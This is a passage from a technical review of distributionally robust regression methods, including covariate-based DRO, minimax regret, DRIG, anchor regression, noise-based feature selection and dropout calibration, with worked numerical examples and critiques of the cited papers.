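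In this method, nature can select patients only by their covariates, whereas in the method Duchi and Namkoong studied, it can reweight whole records, including outcomes. Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a line through the origin, fitted with absolute loss. In 85% of the population, $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $Y$ is $X$ plus standard Gaussian noise. In the other 15%, $X$ is uniform between $-1$ and 0 and $Y=-X$ exactly. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, with an average loss of 0.80 in the majority and 1 in the minority. If nature can reweight whole records, it mostly selects majority patients with large label noise. If it can use only the covariates, the label noise averages out and the minority has more influence on the fit.

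A slope of about 0.63 would give both groups an average loss of 0.82. The paper puts the slope with the best uniform performance near 0 and describes the groups' losses there as similar, but at a slope of 0 the minority's loss is 0.50 and the majority's is 0.92.

$r_\theta(x)$ is hard to estimate because most datasets contain only one outcome for each set of covariates. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the covariates and pool information from similar patients. Their method reduces to ordinary training if they assume that the expected loss hardly changes, and it reweights whole records if they allow the loss to change arbitrarily fast. Their guarantee converges slowly when there are many covariates, although the method did better than this in their simulations.

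They also tested it on real data. When the task was to predict how similar people judge two words to be, ordinary training did almost no better than chance on roughly the hardest 5% of pairs. Reweighting whole records nearly halved that error, and reweighting by covariates reduced it further. For predicting reoffending, they divided the population into two groups in seven different ways, such as Black and non-Black defendants, and compared error rates in the worse-off group of each split. With their smaller smoothness setting, reweighting by covariates lowered this error by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on six splits and raised it by 0.4 points on the seventh. One version of whole-record reweighting raised it by 4 to 11 points on all seven.

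The assumption that $Y$ given $X$ stays fixed fails if an unrecorded variable also affects the outcome. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to cases where knowing that variable changes the expected loss by at most a stated amount. In the hospital example, the variable could be the type of monitor, provided the training data include patients measured with the poor monitor.

### Loss or regret

Label noise also raises a more general objection to DRO. Some populations are harder to predict than others whatever the model, and minimising the worst-case loss concentrates on them. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two populations and a model that predicts a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6. The outcome is always 0.1 in one population, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other.

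| Prediction | Squared loss, outcome always 0.1 | Squared loss, outcome 0 or 1 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6, which is slightly better in the unpredictable population and much worse in the predictable one. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst regret across populations, where regret is the difference between a model's loss in a population and the lowest loss any candidate achieves there. This criterion selects 0.3.

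Minimising regret can also lead to a poor choice, as they show with three other models. The first has losses of 0 and 1 in two populations, the second 0.5 and 0.9, and the third 0.501 and 0.4 (the extra 0.001 stands for an arbitrary small number in their example). The worst regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.501, so minimising the worst regret selects the second model. DRO selects the third, which is arguably the better choice.

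For squared loss, regret has a simple meaning. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, start from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-h(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(h_0(X)-h(X))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big],$$

where $h$ is the model and $h_0(x)$ is the average outcome at $x$. The variance term is the same for every model, so it cancels when one subtracts the loss of the best candidate. What remains is how much farther the model is from the true averages than that candidate, in mean squared distance.

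Agarwal and Zhang's method has to fit the best model for every population in the set, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. Hastings and colleagues avoid this by training an adversary to find functions of the covariates that correlate with the model's errors. They prove that this gives the same solution for squared loss if the adversary's function class is rich enough.

The objection applies to noise injection as well. A worse instrument makes the outcome harder to predict from the readings, so the worst-case loss is always at the noisiest hospital in the set. Suppose the second hospital's noise in the running example may have any variance $s$ between 0 and 0.5. The best slope for a given $s$ is $1/(1+s)$, and the regret of a slope $b$ is

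$$(1+s)\Big(b-\frac{1}{1+s}\Big)^2.$$

For each $b$ the largest regret is at $s=0$ or $s=0.5$. Making the two equal gives $b=1/\sqrt{1.5}\approx0.82$.

| Slope | Loss, exact readings | Loss, noise variance 0.5 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.167 |
| 0.82 (smallest worst regret) | 1.03 | 1.37 | 0.034 |
| 2/3 (smallest worst loss) | 1.11 | 1.33 | 0.111 |

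A modeller can get the slope of 0.82 by injecting noise of variance 0.22 instead of 0.5. Adding the full noise to 45% of the training readings and leaving the rest exact has the same effect, and is equivalent to Yang and colleagues' weighted objective with $\lambda=0.45$. The slope of 0.82 keeps the model close to the best available at every hospital in the range. The slope of $2/3$ is better for limiting the errors that patients experience, since a prediction error does the same harm whether or not another model could have avoided it.

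## Noise fitted to several populations

With the methods described so far, the modeller decides which errors to guard against before seeing a second population. But developers often have data from several populations, such as patients from different hospitals or from different years at one hospital. Each such dataset is an environment. The differences between environments show how populations vary in practice, and the modeller can use them to protect against larger differences of the same kind.

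Shen and colleagues build on this idea with a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). DRIG uses the noise already present in the data rather than injecting more. It is meant for shifts in which the covariates change before the outcome occurs, so the outcome responds to the change.

### Learning the directions of shift

Let the vector $Z^e$ hold a patient's covariates and outcome in environment $e$. It follows a linear causal model,

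$$Z^e=BZ^e+\varepsilon^e.$$

The matrix $B$ contains the effects of the recorded variables on one another and is the same in every environment. The vector $\varepsilon^e$ contains everything else that affects the variables. In this literature it is called noise, but it need not be recording error and can include unrecorded causes, such as a patient's salt intake. Its components may be correlated, because a hidden cause can affect both a covariate and the outcome, and its distribution may differ between environments. Let $S^e=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$ be its second-moment matrix.

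Environment 0 is the reference. It must have the least noise, meaning that no weighted sum of the noise terms has a larger mean square there than in any other environment. The modeller can check this without knowing $B$, because it is equivalent to the same ordering of the second moments of the recorded variables. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker condition for cases where no single environment qualifies.

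If $L_e(b)$ is the expected squared error of coefficients $b$ in environment $e$, and the weights $\omega_e$ sum to one, DRIG minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(b)=L_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(L_e(b)-L_0(b)\big).$$

This is least squares on the reference environment when $\gamma=0$ and on the pooled data when $\gamma=1$. Larger values of $\gamma$ extrapolate. For two equally weighted environments and $\gamma=4$, the objective is $2L_1-L_0$, which doubles the observed difference between the environments.

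The guarantee follows from the linearity of the model. The residual $Y-b^{\top}X$ is a weighted sum $w_b^{\top}\varepsilon$ of the noise terms, with weights $w_b$ that depend on $b$ and $B$ but not on the environment. Therefore $L_e(b)=w_b^{\top}S^ew_b$, and

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(b)=w_b^{\top}M_\gamma w_b,\qquad M_\gamma=S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S^e-S^0).$$

Suppose a new population has the same $B$ but noise $v$ with second moments $\mathbb{E}[vv^{\top}]\preceq M_\gamma$, where $\preceq$ is the ordering used to choose the reference environment. Its loss is then at most $\mathcal{L}_\gamma(b)$, with equality if its second moments are exactly $M_\gamma$. DRIG therefore minimizes the worst-case loss over all such populations, without needing an estimate of $B$. As with dropout and additive noise, the same distribution is worst for every $b$. But here the environments determine the shape of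 the ambiguity set, and the modeller chooses only its size $\gamma$ and the weights.

*Functional worst risk minimization* (Kennerberg and Wit, 2025) extends this kind of result to variables that are curves, such as blood pressure over a day. With one reference environment and one shifted environment, the worst-case loss is again a linear combination of the two observed losses.

### A worked example

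Let $X$ be a centred blood pressure with a causal slope of 1 on a severity score, so that $Y=X+\varepsilon_y$. The noise in $X$ has variance 1 in the reference environment and 3 in the other. In both environments its covariance with $\varepsilon_y$ is 0.5, perhaps because an unrecorded disease raises both pressure and severity. If $\varepsilon_y$ has variance 1 and the noise in $X$ has variance $s$, the loss is

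$$s(b-1)^2-(b-1)+1.$$

With equal weights, DRIG's objective is the same expression with $s=1+\gamma$. Its minimiser is

$$b=1+\frac{0.5}{1+\gamma},$$

which gives slopes of 1.5, 1.25 and 1.1 for $\gamma=0$, 1 and 4.

The reference slope is 1.5 because high pressure is also a sign of the unrecorded disease. When pressure varies more for other reasons, it becomes a weaker sign of the disease, and the best slope moves towards the causal slope. If there were no hidden cause and the covariance were zero, the shift would be a pure covariate shift, and DRIG would keep the slope at 1 for every $\gamma$.

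For $\gamma=4$, the guaranteed loss is 0.95 when the noise in $X$ has a mean square of up to 5 and the other moments are unchanged. The set includes a population in which everyone's pressure is two units higher, which the martingale constraint would exclude. It does not include a population in which the hidden disease affects pressure and severity more strongly, because the training environments did not differ in that way.

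Group DRO, which minimises the largest loss among the training environments, gives a slope of 1.17 here. The second environment always has the larger loss, so group DRO fits that environment alone and gives the same result as DRIG with $\gamma=2$. Group DRO has no parameter for protecting against shifts larger than those in training.

As $\gamma$ grows without limit, DRIG's slope approaches the causal slope of 1. In general, convergence to the causal slope requires that the environments differ enough in their covariates and that neither the outcome nor its hidden causes are shifted directly. In another example from Shen and colleagues, the causal slope is 2 and the second environment receives extra noise in both variables. The extra noise in $X$ has mean square 1.25, and its mean product with the extra noise in $Y$ is 0.15. DRIG's slope then approaches $2+0.15/1.25=2.12$. This slope predicts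 better than the causal slope under very strong shifts of this kind, because the shift makes $X$ informative about the change in $Y$.

Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. If the sample covariance in the second environment were 0.6 instead of 0.5, and everything else were exact, the slope for $\gamma=4$ would be 1.14 instead of 1.10.

Without data from the new population, the modeller must choose $\gamma$ from domain knowledge. If covariate readings from that population are available, a variant of DRIG chooses $\gamma$ and the weights to match the readings' second moments. In the example, readings with mean square 5 would give $\gamma=4$. With a single covariate, however, the modeller cannot tell from readings alone whether the new population has more varied pressures or a worse monitor, as the last section showed.

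### Shifts in means: anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed an earlier method that covers the special case in which environments differ only in their means. An anchor $A$ is a variable that nothing in the system influences, such as the hospital, the time period or the experimental batch. Let $R_b=Y-b^{\top}X$ be the residual and $P_AR_b$ its best linear prediction from the anchor. Anchor regression minimises

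$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_b-P_AR_b)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_AR_b)^2\big].$$

If the anchor is the hospital, $P_AR_b$ is each hospital's average residual. The first term is then the variation within hospitals, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on differences between hospitals. To compute the fit, one multiplies the anchor-predicted part of every variable by $\sqrt\gamma$ and runs ordinary least squares.

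With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares on the original data. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) notes that least squares is therefore also guaranteed to be robust against bounded interventions on the anchor. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches two-stage least squares, the standard estimator for instrumental variables. That estimator recovers causal effects only if the anchor influences the outcome solely through the covariates, an assumption that anchor regression's robustness guarantee does not need. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), each value of $\gamma$ corresponds exactly to a class of shifts. The paper also notes that the test data typically lack the anchor. A model trained with hospital labels can thus make predictions at a hospital outside the training set.

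Shen and colleagues prove that the anchor and DRIG objectives are equal for every $b$ if the environments differ from a reference environment only by shifts in means. In the worked example the environments differ only in variance, so all average residuals are zero and anchor regression gives the pooled slope of 1.25 for every $\gamma$. If every pressure in the second environment were instead 1.41 units higher, with no change in variance, the noise in $X$ would again have mean square 3 and both methods would give DRIG's slopes.

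Real environments may differ in both mean and variance. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the causal slope is 2 and the second environment adds a shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to $X$. The pooled slope is 2.31. With $\gamma=5$, anchor regression lowers it to 2.24. DRIG lowers it further, to 2.12, because most of the shift's mean square comes from its variance, which DRIG scales up but anchor regression does not.

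### Noise before and after the outcome

The artificial noise in the earlier sections is added after the outcome has occurred. In the worked example, adding noise of variance 1 to the recorded $X$ of the reference environment doubles the variance of $X$ to 2 but leaves its covariance with $Y$ at 1.5. The fitted slope is therefore 0.75, whereas DRIG's slopes are all above 1.

To see why, suppose first that a disturbance $\delta$ changes the pressure itself. With a causal slope of 1, the outcome changes by $\delta$ too, so the residual changes by $(1-b)\delta$. If the disturbance has mean zero and is independent of everything else, the loss rises by

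$$\mathrm{Var}(\delta)\,(b-1)^2.$$

This penalty is zero at the causal slope. An error $\xi$ in the recorded pressure alone adds the ridge penalty $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)\,b^2$ instead, which is zero only if the model ignores the covariate. Noise before the outcome therefore pulls the slope towards 1, and noise afterwards pulls it towards 0. With variance $\tau^2$ before and $\sigma^2$ after, the best slope in the example is

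$$b=\frac{1.5+\tau^2}{1+\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Rothenhäusler and colleagues draw the same contrast between independent measurement errors, from which they derive the ridge penalty, and shifts that propagate through the causal system.

The following table gives expected squared errors in the example.

| Slope | Noise in $X$ has variance 1 | Variance 3 | Variance 5 | Variance 1, plus recording error of variance 1 |
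|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (DRIG, $\gamma=0$) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 1.25 (DRIG, $\gamma=1$) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.38 |
| 1.1 (DRIG, $\gamma=4$) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 2.12 |
| 1 (causal) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 (artificial noise) | 1.31 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.88 |

The artificial noise gives the best result against recording error but does worse than the causal slope in every other column. The causal slope has the same loss however much the pressures vary, but DRIG with $\gamma=4$ is better throughout the range DRIG covers.

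In this example both kinds of noise lower the slope, so a small amount of artificial noise could have a similar effect to DRIG. For instance, artificial noise of variance 0.2 gives a slope of 1.25. This similarity depends on the sign of the hidden cause's effect. If the covariance were $-0.5$, least squares on the reference environment would give a slope of 0.5. DRIG with $\gamma=4$ would raise it to 0.9, whereas artificial noise of variance 1 would lower it to 0.25.

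A modeller cannot inject noise of the first kind without knowing the causal slope, because each disturbance of the pressure must come with the right change in the outcome. The second environment supplies such pairs of changes, so the modeller does not need to know the slope.

DRIG can also learn about recording error if the training environments differ in that way. Suppose the second environment contains the same kind of patients as the first, but its monitor adds an error of variance 2. Its loss is $L_0(b)+2b^2$, and with equal weights DRIG's objective becomes

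$$L_0(b)+\gamma b^2.$$

This is exactly noise injection with variance $\gamma$, and for $\gamma=1$ the slope is 0.75. In the causal model, the recording error counts as noise in both variables, with opposite signs, because it changes the recorded pressure but not the outcome. Anchor regression cannot learn this from the two environments because their means are the same.

### Directions that training did not show

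DRIG and anchor regression scale up only the shifts seen in the training environments. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies what any method can achieve when the new population also shifts in other directions. In its model, shifts are added to the covariates, the outcome depends linearly on the covariates, and hidden causes may make the noise in the covariates correlated with the noise in the outcome. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang prove that the training data determine the causal coefficients only along directions in which the mean or variance of the covariates shifted.

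For example, the model might also include a cholesterol value that has variance 1, is uncorrelated with blood pressure and has the same distribution in every training environment. Its least-squares slope is 0.5. Cholesterol may raise severity by 0.5 per unit, or it may have no effect and merely accompany a hidden disease. Both explanations fit the training data equally well, but they imply different losses once cholesterol starts to vary for new reasons. The worst-case loss, or robust risk, is then only partly identified, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of possible values.

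Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over the shifts and also over every explanation that fits the training data. Without a further assumption this is infinite, so they assume a bound on the size of the causal coefficients. Let $C$ be the resulting bound on the part that training leaves undetermined. If cholesterol may shift with mean square up to $\gamma'$, its coefficient $b_2$ contributes

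$$(b_2-0.5)^2+\gamma'\,(C+|b_2|)^2$$

to the worst-case loss. The first term is what the model loses on the reference population by moving away from the least-squares slope. The second arises because the true effect could be of size $C$ and opposite in sign to $b_2$.

With $C=1$, the best coefficient is $(0.5-\gamma')/(1+\gamma')$ for $\gamma'<0.5$ and zero for larger shifts. For $\gamma'=0.2$ it is 0.25. Anchor regression and DRIG keep the coefficient at 0.5 however large their own $\gamma$, because the training data gave no sign that cholesterol could shift. For $\gamma'=1$, a coefficient of 0.5 makes the contribution 2.25, compared with 1.25 if the model drops cholesterol.

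The general theorem has the same pattern. For directions seen in training, the lowest achievable worst-case loss levels off as the shifts grow. For unseen directions, it rises in proportion to $\gamma'$. Once the unseen shifts are large enough, the best model does not use the covariates in those directions. Anchor regression is optimal in the limit of very small unseen shifts, but its worst-case loss generally rises faster than the lowest achievable loss. In the example, it rises by 2.25 per unit of $\gamma'$ instead of 1. Kostin and colleagues report analogous results for DRIG. If all the shifts are new, the worst-case loss of anchor regression rises at least as fast as that of pooled least squares.

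Expanding the second term shows how this relates to artificial noise:

$$\gamma'(C+|b_2|)^2=\gamma'C^2+2\gamma'C|b_2|+\gamma'b_2^2.$$

The last part is the ridge penalty from injecting noise of variance $\gamma'$ into cholesterol. If the modeller knows that cholesterol has no causal effect, $C$ is zero and noise injection is exactly right, because a shift in a covariate with no effect can't be distinguished from recording error. Otherwise, the middle part pulls the coefficient further towards zero and can make it exactly zero.

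The advice to drop the covariate assumes that nothing is known about the sign of its effect. Suppose instead that the effect of cholesterol is known from medicine to lie between 0 and 1. The worst added loss is then $\gamma'$ times the larger of $b_2^2$ and $(1-b_2)^2$, and the best coefficient is 0.5 for shifts of any size. The theorem also assumes that the noise in the outcome stays the same, so it does not cover a noisier monitor, because the monitor's recording error would enter the outcome equation, as it does in DRIG's model.

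### Choosing features against the worst population

As the noise added to a feature grows without limit, the effect approaches that of dropping the feature. Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder (2025) use this idea in *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection* to decide which features to collect. For example, a health system may test a long questionnaire in a pilot study and keep only a few questions for routine use. The questions must serve several populations, each of which will later get its own prediction model. The goal is to choose $k$ features that minimize the largest loss among these models.

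Searching over all sets of $k$ features is intractable in general, so Swaroop and colleagues replace the choice between keeping and removing a feature with a continuous one. They add independent Gaussian noise of variance $\alpha_j$ to feature $j$. At $\alpha_j=0$ the feature is intact, and as $\alpha_j$ goes to infinity the noisy version loses all information about it. They add noise rather than shrink the feature by a constant factor because a flexible model can undo the shrinkage with a larger coefficient but cannot recover the information that noise destroys.

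Let $S(\alpha)$ be the vector of noisy features. The noise levels solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \max_i\ \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\big(Y-\mathbb{E}_i[Y\mid S(\alpha)]\big)^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Reg}(\alpha),$$

where $i$ runs over the populations and $\mathrm{Reg}$ is a penalty that favours more noise. The inner loss is that of the best possible predictor in each population. The maximum confirms that the method chooses the noise levels against the worst population. After the optimisation, it keeps the $k$ features with the least noise, and each population's final model trains on these features without noise.

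Unlike in the dropout theorem, where nature chose the noise to do harm, the modeller here chooses it to do as little harm as possible, and nature only picks a population from a known list. The final models gain no protection against recording error, and the guarantee does not cover hospitals outside the list.

To avoid refitting a model at every step, Swaroop and colleagues first estimate the average outcome $\hat\mu_i(x)$ in each population, with whatever model suits the data. The best prediction from a noisy record $s$ is then approximately a weighted average of $\hat\mu_i(x)$ over the patients in the sample. A patient with features $x$ gets a weight proportional to

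$$\exp\Big(-\frac12\sum_j\frac{(x_j-s_j)^2}{\alpha_j}\Big).$$

A feature with a large $\alpha_j$ hardly affects which patients count as similar, so it has little effect on the prediction. The weights are smooth in $\alpha$, so gradient descent can fit $\alpha$ by minimizing the largest loss across the populations or a smoothed version of that maximum.

Separate models matter when a feature's effect changes sign between populations. In a simulation by Swaroop and colleagues with 15 features, five features have opposite effects in two of the three populations. Ordinary lasso tends to miss these five because it fits a single set of coefficients to the pooled data. When methods could select up to five features and the final models were neural networks, the worst population's mean squared error was 1.01 after lasso selection, 0.51 after a group-robust version of lasso and 0.29 after noise-based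 selection. When they could select up to ten, the group-robust lasso did as well as noise-based selection.

The derivation has a flaw, however. To simplify the objective, Swaroop and colleagues drop terms that do not depend on $\alpha$, leaving

$$\min_\alpha\ \max_i\ -\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathbb{E}_i[Y\mid S(\alpha)]^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Reg}(\alpha).$$

The dropped terms add up to $\mathbb{E}_i[Y^2]$, which can differ between populations and so change which one is worst. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the modeller may keep only one of them. The outcome is $3X_1+X_2$ in the first population and $X_2$ in the second. Keeping $X_1$ gives a loss of 1 in both populations, and keeping $X_2$ gives losses of 9 and 0. The original criterion therefore selects $X_1$. The simplified one selects $X_2$, because $X_2$ explains a variance of 1 in each population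 and $X_1$ explains nothing in the second. The two criteria agree if $\mathbb{E}_i[Y^2]$ is the same in every population. Standardising the outcome within each population ensures this, but it changes the goal to limiting the largest share of variance left unexplained in any population.

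## Simulations and the choice of noise level

The theorems for dropout and additive noise hold at any noise level, so they don't determine how much noise to add. For dropout, Blanchet and colleagues propose a rule that sets the level using only the training data. The rule makes the training loss a conservative estimate of the loss on new patients from the same population.

### The calibration rule

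Here the training loss is the minimised dropout objective, averaged over the noise. The population loss is the expected loss on new patients with exact readings. Under ordinary maximum likelihood, the training loss of a large sample falls below the population loss about half the time, because an average of $n$ losses is roughly normal around its expected value. In their 2021 preprint, Blanchet and colleagues call such a training loss "deceivingly small". Dropout noise raises it, and the rule picks $\delta$ so that the increase outweighs the sampling error with probability $1-\alpha$:

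$$\delta=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\qquad c=\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma}{\mu}.$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.28 for a 90% target. If the scale parameter is known, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single patient's loss at the true parameters, so the average loss has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The expected loss rises at rate $\mu$ as $\delta$ increases from zero, so a small $\delta$ adds about $\delta\mu$ to it. Setting this increase equal to $z_{1-\alpha}\sigma/\sqrt n$ gives the rule.

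For a generalised linear model with true coefficients $\beta$,

$$\mu=\frac{1}{a(\phi)}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^d\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(\beta^{\top}X-\beta_jX_j)-\Psi(\beta^{\top}X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[Y\beta^{\top}X\big]\Big).$$

When $\delta$ is small, the noise rarely deletes more than one covariate. The sum contains the effect of deleting each covariate on its own, and the last term comes from scaling up the covariates that remain. In linear regression with error variance $\phi$, the expression reduces to $\sum_j\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[X_j^2]/(2\phi)$, which is the ridge-type penalty from the dropout theorem, per unit of $\delta$.

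The sampling error also shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. If $\delta$ fell faster, the coverage would return to one half. If $\delta$ stayed fixed, the coverage would approach 100%, but the coefficients would not converge to the true ones. At the rate $1/\sqrt n$ they do converge, and their bias is proportional to $c$ and of the same order as their standard errors.

The result assumes that a generalised linear model generated the data and that $\Psi$ has a bounded second derivative. The second condition excludes Poisson regression.

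Blanchet and colleagues reject the more familiar approach of choosing $\delta$ so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with a stated probability, because it ignores the loss function and often gives a very pessimistic $\delta$. For dropout, this approach is also impossible, since the set generally excludes the true distribution whatever $\delta$ is. Finite-sample bounds are another alternative, but they often require bounded data or tight control of the tails, and their constants can be too pessimistic or too hard to compute.

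The third alternative comes from work on Wasserstein balls. It collects the best coefficients for each distribution in the set and enlarges the set until this collection contains the true coefficients with the desired confidence. This also fails for dropout. With a single covariate, mean-one multiplicative noise can only shrink the least-squares slope, so if the sample slope is 0.9 and the true slope is 1, the collection doesn't contain the true slope for any $\delta$.

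### Fifty patients and a hundred covariates

The paper's worked example has $n=50$ and $d=100$. The covariates are independent standard normal variables, every coefficient is 1, and the outcome has normal errors with variance 100. Each $\mathbb{E}[X_j^2]\beta_j^2$ equals 1, so

$$\mu=\frac{100}{2\times100}=0.5.$$

A patient's loss is a constant plus half the square of a standard normal variable, which has variance ½, so $\sigma=0.71$. For $\alpha=0.1$ this gives $c=1.28\times0.71/0.5=1.81$ and

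$$\delta=\frac{1.81}{\sqrt{50}}\approx0.26.$$

Blanchet and colleagues use this example to compare algorithms, not to check coverage, which would be poor. With more covariates than patients, some coefficients fit all 50 outcomes exactly, and the smallest such coefficients have squares that sum to about 152 on average. At these coefficients, the dropout objective, on the scale of squared error, is only the penalty, about $0.34\times152\approx52$, and its minimum is lower still. But no model can have an expected squared error below 100 on new patients. The theorem keeps the number of covariates fixed while the sample grows, and this example is far from that limit.

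### The coverage study

To test the rule, Blanchet and colleagues reduced the number of covariates to ten and simulated 1,000 datasets at each of two sample sizes. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the training loss exceeded the population loss, with reported uncertainties of one or two percentage points.

| Method | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, 80% target | 77% | 79% |
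| Rule, 90% target | 88% | 90% |
| Rule, 95% target | 94% | 94% |
| Dropout, $\delta$ from 10-fold cross-validation | 52% | 49% |
| Ordinary least squares | 40% | 47% |

The rule comes close to its targets, while the other two methods are near or below one half. Least squares does worst at the smaller sample size because fitting ten coefficients lowers the training loss.

The preprint's theorem compares the training loss with the population loss of the true coefficients. The journal version compares it with the population loss of the fitted model, which is the loss a hospital would want to know. Both versions print the same coverage tables. The difference between the two population losses disappears in the limit but not at these sample sizes, so it matters which one the study used.

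Suppose the study kept the coefficients of 1 and the error variance of 100, as its description of "the same linear regression model" suggests. Then $\mu$ is only 0.05, and the 90% target at $n=1{,}000$ requires $\delta=0.57$. With that much noise, the training objective averages about 105.3 in squared error, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The true coefficients have a loss of 100, which is 5.3 below that average. The dropout-trained coefficients are less than half their correct size and have a loss of about 103.5, which is 1.8 below it. A normal approximation gives the following coverage at $n=1{,}000$.

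| Target | $\delta$ | Covers the loss of the true coefficients | Covers the loss of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.38 | 76% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.57 | 87% | 65% |
| 95% | 0.74 | 93% | 63% |

The third column agrees with the published figures to within about a percentage point, and the same calculation for least squares gives 41%. The published table therefore appears to report coverage of the true coefficients' loss. Coverage of the fitted model's own loss is much lower, and it starts to fall once $\delta$ is large enough, because heavier noise also makes the model worse. With 10,000 patients, the approximation gives 73%, 82% and 87% for the fitted model, so the journal's theorem does begin to apply as the sample grows, but slowly.

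### Is covering the loss the right aim?

A model chosen this way need not predict well. In the ten-covariate design with 1,000 patients, dropout noise adds about

$$10\,\delta^2+(1-\delta)^2$$

to the smallest possible squared error of 100. The first term comes from shrinking the coefficients and the second from estimating them. The sum is smallest at $\delta=0.09$, where it is 0.91. Least squares adds 1.00, and the rule's $\delta=0.57$ adds 3.47. The best $\delta$ for prediction falls in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than the rule's. Cross-validation aims at this smaller value, so its coverage of about one half does not mean that it failed.

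A hospital that only wants a cautious estimate of its model's loss doesn't need dropout. It can fit by maximum likelihood and add $z_{1-\alpha}\sigma/\sqrt n$ to the training loss. This gives the same coverage in large samples and doesn't change the coefficients. The dropout objective also bounds the loss under measurement error, but the rule for choosing the noise level doesn't depend on how large those errors are. It prescribes less noise as the first hospital enrols more patients, although this doesn't improve the second hospital's monitor.

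The rule also requires values for $\sigma$ and $\mu$, which a modeller has to estimate in practice. Blanchet and colleagues used the true values in the example with 100 covariates and do not state which values they used in the coverage study. Any consistent estimates preserve the limiting coverage, but the error in $\mu$ can be large in a finite sample. In the ten-covariate design with 1,000 patients, the squared least-squares coefficients sum to 11 on average instead of 10 because estimation error inflates the squares, and the sum has a standard deviation of about 2. A sum of 9 gives $\delta=0.64$, and a sum of 13 gives 0.44. The estimate of $\sigma$ is more reliable, with a typical error of about 6%.

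Weak covariates raise the deletion probability further, because they make $\mu$ smaller and $\mu$ is in the denominator. For the 95% target in this design, $c$ is 23.3, so the rule gives a deletion probability above 1 when there are fewer than 542 patients. If no covariate affects the outcome, $\mu$ is zero and the rule is undefined.

### Computing the dropout fit

After choosing $\delta$, the modeller has to fit the model. With 100 covariates, the exact objective averages over $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ deletion patterns per patient. This average has a closed formula for linear regression, but usually not for other generalised linear models.

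One can approximate dropout by drawing $K$ dropout patterns per patient and minimising the average loss over them. The fitted coefficients are biased because a minimiser is not a linear function of the objective, so averaging many such fits does not generally recover the exact dropout solution. There is also no standard way to choose $K$. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws new patterns at each step, but its steps must run in sequence, which makes them hard to divide among processors.

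Blanchet and colleagues adapt multilevel Monte Carlo, which removes the bias by randomising the number of draws. Each processor carries out the following steps.

1. It draws a whole number $m\ge0$ with probability $r(1-r)^m$ and sets $K=m_0+m$, where the modeller has fixed $m_0$ and $r$ in advance.
2. It draws $2^{K+1}$ deletion patterns for every patient.
3. It fits the model using only the first $2^{m_0}$ patterns. Call the result $\theta_0$.
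4. It fits the model three more times, using all the patterns, the odd-numbered half and the even-numbered half. Call these results $\theta_{\text{all}}$, $\theta_{\text{odd}}$ and $\theta_{\text{even}}$.
5. It returns

$$Z=\theta_0+\frac{\theta_{\text{all}}-\tfrac12(\theta_{\text{odd}}+\theta_{\text{even}})}{r(1-r)^m}.$$

The final estimate is the average of $Z$ over all processors.

To see why the bias disappears, suppose that a fit with $N$ patterns misses the exact solution by $b/N$ on average. At level $K$, the numerator in the formula then averages $b/2^{K+1}-b/2^K=-b/2^{K+1}$. Dividing by the probability of each level makes all levels count fully in the expectation, so the correction averages

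$$-b\Big(\frac1{2^{m_0+1}}+\frac1{2^{m_0+2}}+\cdots\Big)=-\frac{b}{2^{m_0}}.$$

This is exactly the bias of $\theta_0$ with the opposite sign. The proof does not need the bias to have this form. The expected corrections form a telescoping sum whose limit is the exact solution if that solution is unique and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded set.

The odd and even halves use the same patterns as the full fit, so most of the random error cancels in the difference, which reduces the variance. Under further smoothness conditions, the variance of $Z$ is finite if $r<3/4$. The expected work is finite if $r>1/2$. The product of the variance and the expected work is smallest at $r=1-2^{-3/2}\approx0.65$.

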